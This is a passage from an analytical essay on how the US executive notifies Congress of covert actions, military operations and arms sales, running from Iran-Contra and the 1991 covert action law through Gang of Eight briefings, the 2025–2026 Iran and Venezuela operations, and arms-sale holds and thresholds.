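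Covert action law still required notice to the intelligence committees, but Reagan had ordered the CIA not to give it. The administration had therefore used covert action law to avoid one notification duty, and then used an exception within that law to avoid the other. Sporkin wrote that the "key issue in this entire matter" was whether anyone would report to Congress. He suggested briefing only the chairmen and ranking members of the two intelligence committees, and only after the operation had succeeded, but that briefing never took place.

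The United States sold Iran 1,000 TOW missiles in February 1986, then HAWK parts, and later another 500 TOWs. By early November the captors had released three hostages in all. The February sale alone made a profit of more than $6 million. North sent part of it to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, although in October 1984 Congress had banned intelligence agencies from spending money on them.

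Congress had no better information about the help North was organising for the contras. No finding covered it, and Reagan later said he had not known about it. After a newspaper report in August 1985, Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House intelligence committee, asked McFarlane in person whether North was raising money for the contras or giving them military advice. McFarlane denied it, and the committee dropped the matter. Hamilton had done what an overseer should, but he had no other source to check the answer against.

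A weekly magazine in Beirut revealed the secret arms sales to Iran in November 1986, more than fourteen months after Israel's first shipment and nearly ten months after the January 1986 finding. Congress learned of the December 1985 finding later, when Poindexter had to testify under a grant of immunity.

### What "timely" meant

The 1980 law still required notice to the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion". On 17 December 1986 Charles Cooper, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, gave Meese an opinion, *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (Justice Department, 1986), which concluded that Reagan had complied.

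Cooper began with the Constitution, which gives the president "the executive Power". He took this to include all authority over foreign relations that the text does not assign elsewhere, and he relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. He argued that secret diplomacy and intelligence work were central to that authority. Because courts normally read unclear statutes to avoid constitutional conflicts, he concluded that any vague limit on the president's foreign policy powers should be read in the president's favour.

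"Timely" was vague. Cooper read it to mean as soon as the president judged that telling the committees would not interfere with the operation's success, which gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over the date. He also argued from the statute's structure that permission to withhold prior notice would be worth little if the president then had to inform Congress while the operation was still under way. He added that several related operations might count as a single undertaking, which could delay notice of the earliest ones until the last had finished.

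Cooper's constitutional argument was weaker than it looked. In *Curtiss-Wright* the president had acted under a statute, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide what he could do against the wishes of Congress. In a footnote, Cooper conceded that others had dismissed the case's broad language as unnecessary to the decision, though he disagreed. He also said that time pressure had kept him from covering the arguments on both sides.

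Cooper also worked from incomplete facts. He described a diplomatic effort to improve relations with Iran, in which limited arms shipments might also encourage the release of hostages. The finding of December 1985 mentioned no diplomatic aim, but Poindexter had destroyed it a few weeks before Cooper wrote.

The congressional Iran-Contra committees replied in a chapter of their *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), citing what the law's supporters had said in 1980. Huddleston believed that only a lack of time could justify withholding prior notice. Senator Daniel Inouye could imagine withholding it only if the country were under attack. Reagan's officials had months to tell Congress, but said they had kept quiet because a leak might endanger the hostages.

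The committees found no evidence for that fear. The intelligence committees often held secrets whose disclosure could cost American lives. The administration had also shared this secret with Iranian and Israeli officials, Israeli businessmen and private Americans without security clearances. It had dealt throughout with Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian middleman. After a CIA lie detector test in January 1986, the examiner concluded that he had lied on 13 of 15 questions.

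The committees believed the administration had kept quiet because it expected Congress to object and knew that Shultz and Weinberger would not defend the plan. They thought it might have dropped the plan rather than disclose it. If they were right, notice could have stopped the sales without a vote, simply because officials would have had to explain them to someone outside the White House. William Colby, the former CIA director, had made a similar point when Congress was considering the 1980 law, saying that discussing a planned operation with members gave the executive a sense of how Congress would react and helped it avoid being repudiated later.

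The committees' practical objection to Cooper's reading is the hardest to answer. Someone can always make a strong case for keeping a covert action secret, and the case will seem strongest to officials when the plan is most embarrassing. If such a case is enough to justify delaying notice, a president can avoid telling Congress about an operation for as long as it lasts, even if it keeps failing. The Iran sales went on this way for over a year.

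The committees found that the failure to report the contra operation had violated the law, but said only that the silence over Iran had "abused whatever flexibility Congress built into the statute". The 1980 act had left the dispute over the president's powers unresolved, so it was hard to call Reagan's delay plainly illegal.

Cooper's successor, William Barr, later read the 1986 opinion more narrowly. *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action* (Rostow, 1989), a memorandum to the national security adviser, summarised a letter that Barr had drafted. Barr argued that the opinion allowed a president to withhold notice only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life, and only until those circumstances ended. This would rule out withholding notice for convenience, but probably not withholding it over Iran, since the hostages were in danger throughout.

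### The 1990 veto and the 1991 Act

*Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) recommended that Congress be told of every covert action before it began, except in rare cases, and always within 48 hours of the president approving the finding. It also recommended that each finding lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, and that Congress be told of any covert arms shipment worth more than $1 million.

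The Senate passed a bill with the 48-hour deadline in 1988, but it never became law. In October 1989, President George H. W. Bush instead assured the Senate intelligence committee that when he gave no prior notice, he expected to give notice within a few days. He said he would rely on his constitutional authority for any longer delay.

Congress then passed a bill without the deadline, and Bush refused to sign it in November 1990. He objected mainly to its definition of covert action, which included American requests that a foreign government or private person carry out a covert action. The committees had recommended including such requests because Reagan's staff had relied so heavily on foreign governments and private helpers. Bush said officials would not know which conversations with foreign governments they had to report, and that this would hamper ordinary diplomacy. He also disliked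 the language on timely notice in the bill's explanatory statement.

A revised bill dropped the clause on requests, and Bush signed it in August 1991. The covert action provisions are now section 3093 of title 50 of the United States Code, and most correspond to something that went wrong in 1985 and 1986.

A finding must now be in writing. In urgent cases, it may be written up to 48 hours after the decision. Unlike the deadline that the committees had proposed, this limit does not set a deadline for telling Congress.

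A finding cannot authorise something that has already happened, so the ratification clause that Reagan signed in December 1985 would have no legal effect today.

A finding must name every government department or agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must also specify whether the president expects to use any third party, such as a foreign government or a private company. As the Congressional Research Service describes the rule, the finding does not have to identify the third party. The finding of January 1986, which mentioned "third parties" without naming them, might have come close to meeting the third-party requirement.

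**Compliance with other laws.** A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute. This clause leaves open Meese's argument that the Arms Export Control Act did not apply to weapons passed through the CIA. He never argued that a finding could override the act.

Findings are no longer required only for CIA operations. The definition of covert action covers hidden attempts by any part of the government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, so the National Security Council's staff cannot avoid the requirement by running an operation themselves.

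The definition excludes traditional counterintelligence and activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. It also excludes traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities and routine support for them. The statute does not define traditional military activities. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text explained that they meant activities under the control of an American military commander, connected with current or anticipated hostilities, where the United States would openly acknowledge its role in the overall operation.

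The military exception can therefore cover unacknowledged parts of an operation, as long as the wider operation is acknowledged. Soldiers can secretly prepare the ground for a campaign, and conceal who sent them, without a presidential finding. When Bush signed the act, he called the definition unnecessary and said he would consider the armed forces' historic missions when deciding which military activities it covered. Later presidents used the exception heavily.

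### The three levels of notice

Section 3093 keeps the three levels of notice from the 1980 act:

1. **Full committees.** The president normally reports the finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts.
2. **Gang of Eight.** In extraordinary circumstances he may confine prior notice to the eight, but must give his reasons.
3. **No prior notice.** If he tells nobody beforehand, he must inform the committees later and explain why he waited.

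The Gang of Eight option lets the president notify only eight members of Congress, but he must still do so before the action begins. The negotiators in 1991 wanted presidents to save it for operations so sensitive, or so dangerous to life, that as few people as possible should know. They expected the executive branch to limit knowledge of these operations among its own officials in the same way. In 2010 Congress required the president to put his reasons for using the option in writing. It also required him, after 180 days, either to give every member of the two intelligence committees access to the finding or to explain to them all why he still could not.

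A president who gives no prior notice appears to lose the right to tell only the eight and, as the Congressional Research Service reads the statute, must then inform both full committees. A president who wants to keep the audience small therefore has a good reason to brief the eight in advance.

But he can still choose to tell nobody at first, and the law does not specify how long he can wait. Congress kept the phrase "in a timely fashion" from 1980, and the negotiators intended no change in its meaning. Bush's promise of notice within a few days did not bind his successors, and the act did not reject Cooper's reading. If a president today signed a finding like the one of January 1986, he would have to list the agencies involved and eventually explain the delay, but he could still claim, as Reagan's lawyers did, that it was not yet time to tell Congress.

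## 2001 to 2026: notice of covert and military operations

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush started two secret programmes, one to intercept communications without court warrants and the other to detain and interrogate terrorism suspects abroad. Unlike Reagan, who had kept the arms sales to Iran from Congress entirely, Bush's officials told Congress about both programmes, but for years they told only a handful of members. Those members later disagreed with the officials, and with each other, about what they had heard and whether they had approved it.

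### The surveillance briefings

On 4 October 2001 Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some calls and emails between the United States and other countries without the warrants that a 1978 law normally required. Officials first briefed the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees three weeks later. The inspectors general of five agencies reported in 2009 that the NSA's directors had given about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff by January 2007, only 17 of them before the New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005.

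Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that because he could not consult staff or counsel he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The briefing had reminded him of a data-mining project led by John Poindexter, the adviser who had destroyed Reagan's finding in 1986. Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices so he could later prove he had sent it.

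Rockefeller published the letter in December 2005, a few days after the newspaper story. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, replied that Rockefeller had often expressed support for the programme to Cheney. Roberts added that a senator had many tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Both accounts could be true. A member who suspects that a programme is illegal, but fears that ending it might allow an attack, has good reason to sound supportive in meetings and record his doubts afterwards.

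A second dispute concerned a meeting on 10 March 2004. The Justice Department had refused to certify that part of the programme was lawful, and the White House called in congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, who was Bush's counsel at the time of the meeting, told the Senate in 2007 that the leaders had agreed the programme should continue. Rockefeller and two other Democrats who attended, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, denied it. Gonzales had written notes on the meeting a few days later, on Bush's instructions, but members at such briefings normally could not take notes.

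The legal basis for briefing so few people was weak. The Gang of Eight option applies to covert action. Intercepting communications is intelligence collection, and agencies must keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about that. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, made this argument to Bush in January 2006, and a Congressional Research Service memorandum reached much the same conclusion that month. Officials nevertheless still take sensitive collection programmes to the Gang of Eight, or to a "Gang of Four" made up of the two committees' chairs and senior minority members, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither the statute nor the committees' rules provide for the Gang of Four, but committee leaders have reportedly accepted it.

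### The interrogation briefings

The CIA's interrogation programme was a covert action, so the agency should have given at least eight members of Congress prior notice. In August 2002 it began waterboarding Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner captured in Pakistan that March. Waterboarding means strapping a prisoner down and pouring water over a cloth on his face so that he feels he is drowning. The agency first described its harsh methods to Pelosi and Porter Goss, the senior members of the House committee, on 4 September, and to their Senate counterparts, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, later that month.

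In 2009 Pelosi, by then Speaker, said officials had told her at the briefing that they were not using waterboarding. According to the CIA's list of briefings, the session covered techniques the agency had already used. Goss, who later ran the CIA, wrote that members had understood what the agency was doing and supported it. Leon Panetta, the CIA director who sent the list to Congress, warned that it relied on officials' recollections and that members would have to judge its accuracy themselves.

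Graham had better evidence than most because he had recorded his daily activities in notebooks for decades. When the CIA told him that he had attended four briefings on interrogation in 2002, he checked the notebooks and found only one. He said the agency then accepted that he was right. The notebooks showed that the agency's records of its own notices were unreliable, though they could not settle what Pelosi had heard.

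After a briefing in February 2003, Harman wrote to the CIA's general counsel to ask whether Bush had approved the methods, and advised the agency not to destroy its videotapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation. The counsel declined to discuss the policy deliberations, and the CIA destroyed the tapes in November 2005.

The full committees learned of the programme on 6 September 2006, the day Bush acknowledged it publicly. The Senate intelligence committee's 2014 report found that 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody by then, so notice had been restricted for almost the whole programme.

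### The arguments for and against narrow briefings

According to a 2013 Congressional Research Service summary, supporters of restricted briefings say the procedure protects the most sensitive operations while still involving Congress. They add that members who attend can object directly to the president and congressional leaders and, if that fails, withhold money through the budget until the executive changes course.

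Critics reply that these members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss the matter with their committee colleagues. They also say that presidents have overused the procedure, that officials disclosed too little for anyone to oversee the programme properly, and that they sometimes gave members no chance to approve or disapprove.

The surveillance programme supports much of the critics' case. Rockefeller could have tried to cut its funding, but he would have needed a majority of colleagues who did not know it existed. When the story broke, Bush defended the programme partly by saying that leaders in Congress had been briefed on it more than a dozen times. The briefings helped him argue that the programme had proper oversight, even though the members briefed could not investigate it or organise opposition. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, told the inspectors general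 that no member had ever suggested stopping it. But members who could not get advice or share their doubts were unlikely to suggest it.

Bush's officials had a fair point about secrecy, since the programme stayed secret for four years. But the leak that exposed it came at least partly from inside the executive branch. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had tipped off the New York Times. Restricting notice to a few members of Congress does not prevent such leaks.

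The Congressional Research Service could not determine from the public record whether presidents had limited the procedure to the highly sensitive operations Congress had in mind, whether they had given reasons each time they used it, or whether the eight had ever decided to inform the full committees.

### The 2010 reforms

In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to take away the president's control of restricted notice. Its bill would have repealed the Gang of Eight provision and let each committee write its own procedures for sensitive briefings. On 8 July the White House threatened a veto. The House eventually accepted the Senate's milder changes, which President Obama signed in 2010.

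These changes required presidents to put in writing their reasons for limiting notice to the eight, which they could previously give orally. They also introduced the 180-day deadline for sharing the finding with both full committees or explaining the refusal. The president must also tell the committees' other members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms.

Congress also tightened the rules on updates, which presidents had sometimes neglected. The president must notify the eight in writing of significant changes to an operation. In deciding whether a new step is significant enough to report, he must consider whether it:

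- carries a significant risk of loss of life
- needs wider legal authority
- costs significant money or other resources
- might expose intelligence sources or methods
- could seriously damage diplomatic relations if it leaked.

Under these rules, if the 180 days had run from the first briefing on the interrogation programme in September 2002, the full committees would have received either the details or a written refusal by early March 2003. That was three and a half years before they actually heard anything. After a refusal, they would at least have known what to ask about.

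But the president alone judges whether his reasons are good enough, and the law sets no penalty for a poor explanation. The 180-day rule also applies only to covert action, so it would not cover a president who, like Bush, departed from the general duty to inform the committees by telling only four or eight members about a surveillance programme.

### Operations under a military label

The reforms also left the exemption for traditional military activities in place, so the same people can carry out much the same operation with or without the exemption, depending on the legal authority they act under. In May 2011 Navy SEALs killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan under the CIA's authority, which made the raid a covert action. If they had acted under ordinary military authority, the duty to notify the intelligence committees beforehand would not have applied.

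The military can apply the exemption broadly by calling its work "operational preparation of the environment", a term defined in Pentagon doctrine but not in any statute. It can mean scouting a target at close range, building infrastructure in a country where troops might later fight, or secretly collecting intelligence. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon used the label wherever there was the "slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation". Work with that label often escaped review by the intelligence committees, and the committees that oversee the military lacked the authority to examine it as intelligence.

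The exemption for routine support does not cover recruiting or training foreigners to help a military operation, or secretly swaying public opinion in the target country. The Congressional Research Service places such work under the covert action rules because the work is itself an attempt to influence events abroad, often long before anyone has approved a war.

Congress has also widened the exemption. For years government lawyers disagreed over whether a secret military cyber operation needed a finding. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, Congress declared that these operations can be traditional military activities, even when there are no hostilities. The legislators who negotiated the act were impatient with the executive branch's caution and said it had "squandered years" on the question. They wanted the military to act faster and accepted that this meant later notice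 to Congress.

Military operations have notice rules of their own. Reports go mainly to the four defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber. Some of their members also sit on the intelligence committees, so the two groups are not completely cut off from each other. The main rules, as the Congressional Research Service described them in 2023, are:

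| Activity | Law | Who receives notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 50 U.S.C. 3093 | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts |
| Sensitive military operation: killing or capturing specific people, defending US or partner forces, or freeing a captive | 10 U.S.C. 130f | Defence committees | In writing within 48 hours afterwards |
| Sensitive military cyber operation against a country or terrorist group with which the US is not openly fighting | 10 U.S.C. 395 | Defence committees | In writing within 48 hours afterwards |
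| Use of a cyber weapon | 10 U.S.C. 396 | Defence committees | In writing within 48 hours afterwards |
| Developing a cyber weapon | 10 U.S.C. 396 | Defence committees | Every quarter |
| Clandestine preparation for future operations, up to $15 million | 10 U.S.C. 127f | Defence committees | Every quarter |

If someone leaks a sensitive operation, the defense secretary must notify the committees immediately, as far as practicable. The committees may then learn of it no sooner than the public does.

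Notice within 48 hours after a single raid or cyberattack comes too late to influence it. Notice is more useful when the military plans a series of operations, because legislators who learn of the first can object to the next. Even then, they need accurate information and some way to make the executive listen.

Larger uses of force come under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. If Congress has not declared war, the president must also report to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The president must then end the fighting within 60 days unless Congress authorises it, with up to 30 more days allowed for a safe withdrawal. The law also let Congress order the forces out at any time by concurrent resolution, but the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chadha* cast serious doubt on that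 power.

### Iran and Venezuela, June 2025 to January 2026

On the night of 21 June 2025, Washington time, American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said officials had notified Congress after the aircraft were safely out of Iran. But some leaders knew sooner, and the split was mostly along party lines. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, heard in advance. The White House said it had also called Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, beforehand, though the call gave him no details. It said it could not reach Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, until later. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, heard only afterwards.

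That would have been hard to justify for a covert action, because the Gang of Eight option requires the president to tell leaders of both parties. But this was an open military attack, and the War Powers Resolution does not specify whom he must consult. President Trump sent his formal report on 23 June. On 27 June the Senate rejected, by 53 votes to 47, a resolution to prevent further attacks without its approval.

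In September 2025 the United States began bombing boats that it accused of carrying drugs from Latin America. The first strike was on 2 September. Trump announced it himself and reported it to Congress two days later. Over the next four months the strikes killed more than 100 people. Notice given after a strike might have been useful in this campaign, because members of Congress knew about the first strike long before most of the others took place.

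Members used this time to ask for the legal reasoning. In late October officials briefed a group of Republican senators on it but left out the Democrats, including Warner. When the 60 days ran out in early November, the Justice Department told Congress that the limit did not apply. It argued that the strikes were not "hostilities" because the people on the boats could hardly endanger American forces, a reading that would exempt attacks on people who cannot fight back.

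In late November the Washington Post reported the most damaging fact, that a second attack on 2 September had killed two survivors of the first. Both armed services committees began inquiries, and in December the admiral who had commanded the operation showed members the video. Congress then used the annual defence act to withhold a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the committees unedited footage of the strikes. This mild penalty was meant to obtain information and did not restrict the campaign. Attempts to end the strikes failed in the Senate in October and in the House in December.

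Trump also authorised covert action in Venezuela, and confirmed this to reporters on 15 October after a newspaper revealed it. As is usual with findings, neither the White House nor the committees published the date of any notice or said who had received it, so outsiders could not check whether it came before the action started. Any member who had read the finding still could not discuss the authorisation in public, even though Trump had done so.

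On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said officials had called members of Congress immediately after the operation. He argued that advance notice would have endangered the mission, which depended on conditions that might arise on any of several nights. Trump added that Congress tended to leak. Rubio also presented the raid as law enforcement instead of war, saying the military had supported the arrest of an indicted fugitive. Several Democrats said officials had assured them in earlier briefings that the administration was not seeking a change of government.

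Five days later the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution against further military action in Venezuela, with five Republicans in favour. Rubio then promised in writing that the administration would seek approval before any major military operation there, circumstances permitting. Two of the five Republicans changed sides, and on 14 January Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie to defeat the resolution. Reagan had also won over doubtful senators with a letter before the AWACS vote of 1981. But Rubio's promise was much vaguer than Reagan's conditions, and Congress did not write it into law.

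### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Rubio had briefed the Gang of Eight on Iran four days earlier. The White House said he called all eight again before the attack and reached seven. Both parties therefore had some warning, an improvement on June 2025. But the president had already decided to attack, and the calls gave members no real chance to change his mind. Trump sent the formal report on 2 March, and both chambers rejected resolutions to stop the war that week.

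The 60-day limit fell on 1 May, by which time a ceasefire had mostly held since early April. That day Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", while making clear that the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). His officials argued that the 60-day count had therefore stopped. A month later, government watchdogs began a review that the law requires for long conflicts. Gardenswartz and Bull (2026), in *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*, noted that the watchdogs' announcement acknowledged a conflict of more than 60 days, even as officials maintained that it had ended.

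On the same day, 3 June, the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution by Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, directing Trump to withdraw American forces from the war. The Senate adopted it on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, with four Republicans supporting it and one Democrat opposing it. The resolution would have failed on a tie if two absent Republicans had come and voted no, as Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026) explained.

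*US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) called this the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities. That is true only of concurrent resolutions. Congress had passed joint resolutions against American involvement in Yemen in 2019 and against war with Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed both and Congress failed to override him. The Meeks resolution never went to Trump, so he could not veto it, but most lawyers doubt that it bound him for the same reason. *House delivers rebuke to Trump with vote to end Iran war* (ABC News, 2026) described it as "largely symbolic" when the House passed it. Trump dismissed the Senate vote as "meaningless" (Reuters, *Rebuking Trump, US Senate joins House in vote to end Iran war*, 2026).

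The resolution may have added to the political pressure on Trump, but it did not stop the war. The next day the Senate rejected a joint resolution that would have been binding if it had become law. Trump had just met Republican senators and complained angrily about the earlier vote. Two of them changed sides and said they wanted to give his negotiations with Iran more room.

Two weeks later the war resumed. American forces struck Iran on 7 July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships, and Trump notified Congress in a letter dated 10 July, which would be about a day after the 48-hour deadline. He called the strikes "defensive" and "limited" but wrote that American forces remained ready to take further action. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) said this suggested an open-ended operation. Trump cited his constitutional authority as commander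 in chief and did not ask Congress for approval.

The House passed another resolution on 23 July, by 214 votes to 208. Four American troops had died in the Middle East a few days before, according to Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026). The Senate rejected a similar measure on the day of the House vote, and rejected the House resolution on 24 September by 50 votes to 49. DeCamp pointed out in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026) that this defeat did not cancel the resolution both chambers had adopted in June. Congress's instruction to end the war therefore still stood, but nobody had a reliable way to enforce it.

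Members of Congress knew about the Iran war from its first day and voted on it more than ten times in the Senate alone, but they lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to overcome a veto. In November 2026, Democrats won what CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war* called "decisive" majorities in both chambers from January, which should make it easier to pass a joint resolution. But Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, found that even this victory gave Congress no straightforward way to end the conflict.

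## 2012 to 2026: holds, emergency waivers and small sales in arms exports

Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to stop an arms sale over a president's veto. But one senior committee member can often delay a sale for months by objecting before the president has formally notified Congress. This objection, called a hold, has no legal force, though administrations have usually respected it. Since 2019, however, secretaries of state from both parties have declared emergencies to sell weapons without waiting for Congress.

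### One sale, step by step

The Congressional Record, the official account of Congress's proceedings, contains a notice of a planned sale to Denmark worth $318.4 million, including $270.2 million of major defence equipment. The sale illustrates the present procedure, which the sponsors of a later bill on AI chip exports used as a model.

The State Department normally gives the Senate and House foreign affairs committees informal notice of such a sale 20 to 40 calendar days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. It has used this system, which it calls "tiered review", since 2012. Members can ask questions and raise objections in confidence. Tina Kaidanow, a senior State Department official, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that the confidentiality protected relations with the buyer. When a company wants to sell weapons directly to a foreign buyer, the committees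 hear even sooner, because the department forwards the licence application to them as soon as it arrives.

If no senior member places a hold, the formal notice follows. The Pentagon's arms sales agency sent Congress the notice of the sale to Denmark with a covering letter that promised a press release once the notice was delivered. Each notice explains why the United States wants to make the sale, but the explanation can be very thin. In July 2025 the agency told Congress that rising costs had added $100 million to a sale to Kuwait. The justification printed in the Congressional Record was that the sale would improve the security of an ally that was "a force for political stability and economic progress in the Middle East".

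The public hears about company sales much later. The law requires the government to publish notices of these sales "in a timely manner", but in February 2026 the State Department (2026) published a batch of 49, and it had sent the first of them to Congress on 2 July 2025. After a seven-month delay, outside groups cannot raise an alarm within a 30-day review period.

Denmark belongs to NATO, so its review period was 15 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate's count appears to start when the Congressional Record prints the notice. A senator who opposes a government-to-government sale to a close ally can ask the full Senate to take a disapproval resolution out of committee after five days, instead of the usual ten. The ten-day wait still applies to company sales, so a senator opposing one could have to wait for ten of the 15 days.

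The Senate then debates that request for at most an hour and the resolution itself for at most ten, without amendments. These limits prevent opponents from filibustering the resolution, so a simple majority can pass it. The House gives a disapproval resolution priority over most other business, but only after the foreign affairs committee has approved it for a vote.

When the review period ends, the government can make its formal offer. If nobody has objected, the informal and formal stages together take five to ten weeks. Congress can still stop or change the sale by passing an ordinary law at any time until delivery. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice of a shipment if the chair and ranking member of either committee ask for it. For ten years after the original notice, the president must also tell Congress, at least 45 days before delivery, about any upgrade that makes the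 equipment more capable or sensitive than the notice described. A large enough upgrade requires a new formal notice and review period.

The thresholds for formal notice were the same in March 2026 as in August 2024:

| | NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | All other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Review period | 15 days | 30 days |
| Major defence equipment | $25 million | $14 million |
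| Other defence articles and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction services (government sales only) | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms (company sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |

On 22 July 2025 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 27 to 23, along party lines, for a bill that would raise the threshold for notifying Congress of major equipment sales to $105 million for close allies and $30 million for everyone else. The Trump administration had asked for less, a threshold of $55 million or more for NATO allies, according to Shetty (2025), *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*. LegiList's page on the bill, *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action after the committee vote.

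The defence industry had lobbied for higher thresholds. In 2023 the Aerospace Industries Association urged Congress to tie them to inflation, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *New House Bill Would Increase Risks of U.S. Arms Sales Harming Critical*. In 2024 a House task force complained that the thresholds had not kept up with prices since 2003, and that Congress therefore took too long over a small number of sales. Colby Goodman, a researcher at Transparency International, replied that the bill would not speed up sales because most delays happen inside the executive branch.

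Inflation justifies only part of the bill. Consumer prices are about three and a half times what they were in 1981, when Congress set the $14 million threshold, so that amount is equivalent to roughly $50 million today. Raising the threshold to $30 million would still leave it lower in real terms than in 1981. But the $25 million threshold for close allies dates from 2002, and adjusting it for inflation would raise it only to about $45 million, less than half of what the committee approved.

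### Why a hold can matter more than a vote

The State Department "generally will not formally notify" a sale while a hold is in place, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State’s Role in Arms Transfers* (2020). But the law does not prevent the department from going ahead despite a hold, as long as it sends the formal notice and waits out the review period.

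A hold is nevertheless much easier to use than a disapproval resolution. One person can place a hold, whereas overriding a veto of a resolution takes hundreds of members. A hold also comes before the government has publicly committed itself to the buyer, when it can most easily change or drop the sale. And a hold has no time limit, while the formal review period lasts at most 30 days.

Holds also change what happens when Congress does nothing. The sale waits until the member who placed the hold agrees to let it proceed. Custom has thus given a few senior members something close to a right of consent, which the law does not give Congress as a whole. Administrations probably accept this because the same committees handle the State Department's nominations and legislation and will review the next sale.

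As chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Senator Bob Menendez of New Jersey held up a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey for many months, partly because Turkey was blocking Sweden from joining NATO. Turkey approved Sweden's membership in January 2024, after Menendez had given up the chair, and within days the State Department formally notified Congress of the $23 billion sale. Other governments were also pressing Turkey, so the hold was only one of its reasons to give way, but the hold kept up pressure for longer than a disapproval resolution could have.

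Holds are easy to criticise because a member can place one without a vote, a public explanation or a deadline for lifting it. A buyer may wait a year for an answer because one legislator has doubts that most of Congress does not share.

### What the count of resolutions leaves out

Between 1974 and May 2022, members of Congress introduced 274 resolutions against arms sales, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and none blocked a sale. Of these, 243 concerned government-to-government sales, 25 concerned company sales, and six concerned agreements to share technical help or let foreigners manufacture American weapons.

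The total is higher than the number of disputes because members often file several resolutions against the same sale. In March and April 1976, House members filed six resolutions against a single sale of C-130 transport aircraft to Egypt.

Members have introduced more resolutions since 2022, but by March 2026 no resolution had blocked a sale. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont forced several votes on weapons for Israel. On 20 November 2024 the Senate rejected three of his resolutions, on tank rounds, mortar rounds and bomb guidance kits. None received more than 19 votes. His resolution against a sale of assault rifles received 27 votes on 30 July 2025, from more than half of the Democrats, but 70 senators opposed it.

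These votes showed the administration and Israel that support for the sales was falling among Democrats, but they did not bring Congress close to stopping one. Sanders had filed the 2024 resolutions in September, so the 15-day review periods were long over when the Senate voted. Congress could still have passed a new law to block weapons that had not yet been delivered.

A sale can fall through even after a resolution against it fails. In 2016 the Obama administration was preparing to sell Pakistan eight F-16 fighters. An attempt to advance a resolution against the sale failed in March, but members of Congress still objected to using American military aid to pay for the aircraft, and the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer, which expired in late May. In a tally of resolutions, this counts as a defeat for the sale's opponents, even though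 Pakistan never got the aircraft.

The tally also leaves out delays caused by holds, and changes such as Reagan's removal of the Stingers from the Saudi sale in 1986. Because the informal stage is confidential, outsiders can rarely tell how many other sales administrations have postponed, reduced or abandoned after a private objection.

### The emergency of May 2019

Holds frustrated the first Trump administration most over the war in Yemen, where a coalition led by Saudi Arabia had been bombing the Houthi movement since 2015. The United Nations estimated that coalition airstrikes had caused 10,852 of the 17,640 civilian casualties from combat by November 2018. One strike in August 2018 hit a school bus and killed 51 people, 40 of them children. Press reports suggested that American companies might have made the bomb.

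Members of Congress responded by placing holds on sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the coalition's most active members. By May 2019 they were holding up 15 transfers, six of them for more than a year. The held transfers included at least $3.8 billion of precision-guided munitions and related items.

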